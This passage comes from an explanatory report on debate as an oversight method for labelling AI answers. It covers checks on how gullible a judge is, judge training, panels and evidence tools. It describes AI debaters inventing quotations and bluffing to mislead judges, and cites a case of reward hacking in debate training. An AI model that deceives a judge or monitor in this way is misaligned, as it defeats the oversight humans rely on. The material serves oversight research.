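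Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage over the judge before using debate to label answers. The test takes little effort because it requires no debates. If the critic has no advantage, the developer needs a better critic or can skip the debate. If the critic has a large advantage but the judge's verdicts don't improve, the problem is probably in how the judge uses the criticism.

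A developer can measure the judge's gullibility directly by adding false objections to some transcripts, such as an invented quotation or a sum with the wrong total, and counting how many the judge believes. It should also add genuine objections of similar length and tone, because otherwise a judge who rejects everything would pass. If the judge accepts 80% of the genuine objections and 40% of the false ones, the model at the start of this section predicts an accuracy of 70%. The developer needs to know only whether each objection is sound, so it can run this check on unsettled questions. However, a strong debater may invent subtler falsehoods than the developer can.

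For the fourth check, the developer increases the number of drafts each copy gets, say from 1 to 4 to 16, and plots the judge's accuracy. A rising line is good evidence only up to the strength tested. A flat line is ambiguous, because the extra drafts may not have made the debaters any stronger. Kenton and colleagues saw no substantial change in accuracy when they cut drafts from four to one, although four drafts did seem to raise a debater's rating. If the developer is training debaters, the warning sign is a reward that rises while accuracy on questions with known answers falls. That happened when Alice trained alone in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and without an answer key the rising reward would have looked like progress.

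Passing all four checks doesn't guarantee good verdicts on harder questions. A judge who can follow arguments about a short program may be unable to follow them about a long one. The developer can at least sort the test questions by difficulty and check whether debate helps less on the harder ones. If it does, verdicts on still harder questions deserve little trust.

### Better judges, panels and evidence tools

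A judge can improve with a little practice. Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo up to four example debates with the right answers, which raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse when shown examples, but improved when trained to predict the right answer on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate.

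Having an AI judge reason before it answers has had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that it tended to make no difference or do harm, perhaps because the weaker judges trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. In the 2026 experiments, the judges that checked claims benefited most from a critic, and the judge without its hidden reasoning was easy to fool. The results may differ because the newer models are better at checking. A developer should test the judge with and without reasoning rather than assume that reasoning helps.

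Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round when a human judge wants to stop after the first round or immediately after switching sides. Of the wrong debate verdicts, 25% came after a single round and 8% came immediately after the judge switched sides. Another round would give the other debater a chance to answer whatever had just convinced the judge. But more conversation doesn't always help. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

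Discarding uncertain verdicts also improves accuracy, but less on some questions than on others. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 75% confident, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% left little more than a quarter of the verdicts and added only one percentage point, so even very confident people were wrong about a quarter of the time.

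A panel of judges can correct mistakes that its members make independently. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If the judges are misled so often that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. A panel also can't correct an error that all the judges share.

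Khan and colleagues gained 4 percentage points of accuracy by taking a majority of three verdicts from the same AI judge, and further votes added nothing. More votes even out random variation in one model's answers, but they can't remove a mistake it makes every time. In Carro and colleagues' study, a vote among human judges, weighted by their confidence, was 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had learned from the debate.

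Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach agreement. Where agreement was optional, copies in the minority gave up a correct view more often than a false one (26% against 18%). Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. All of these AI judges were told to start from a true or a false belief. A developer who wants a panel would probably be safest using different models or people and counting their votes without making them agree.

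Evidence tools can make a bluff easier to detect without making the judge any smarter. Checked quotations do this in the reading test, and a simple text search could have exposed many of the quotations Bob invented in the mathematics debates. For a disputed program, the judge could run the input on which the critic says it fails. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. These tools settle individual facts, so they help most when the judge lacks information and less when the debaters agree on the facts but dispute what follows from them. Khan and colleagues also warn that stronger models may know things from their training that they can't easily cite and no tool can easily verify.
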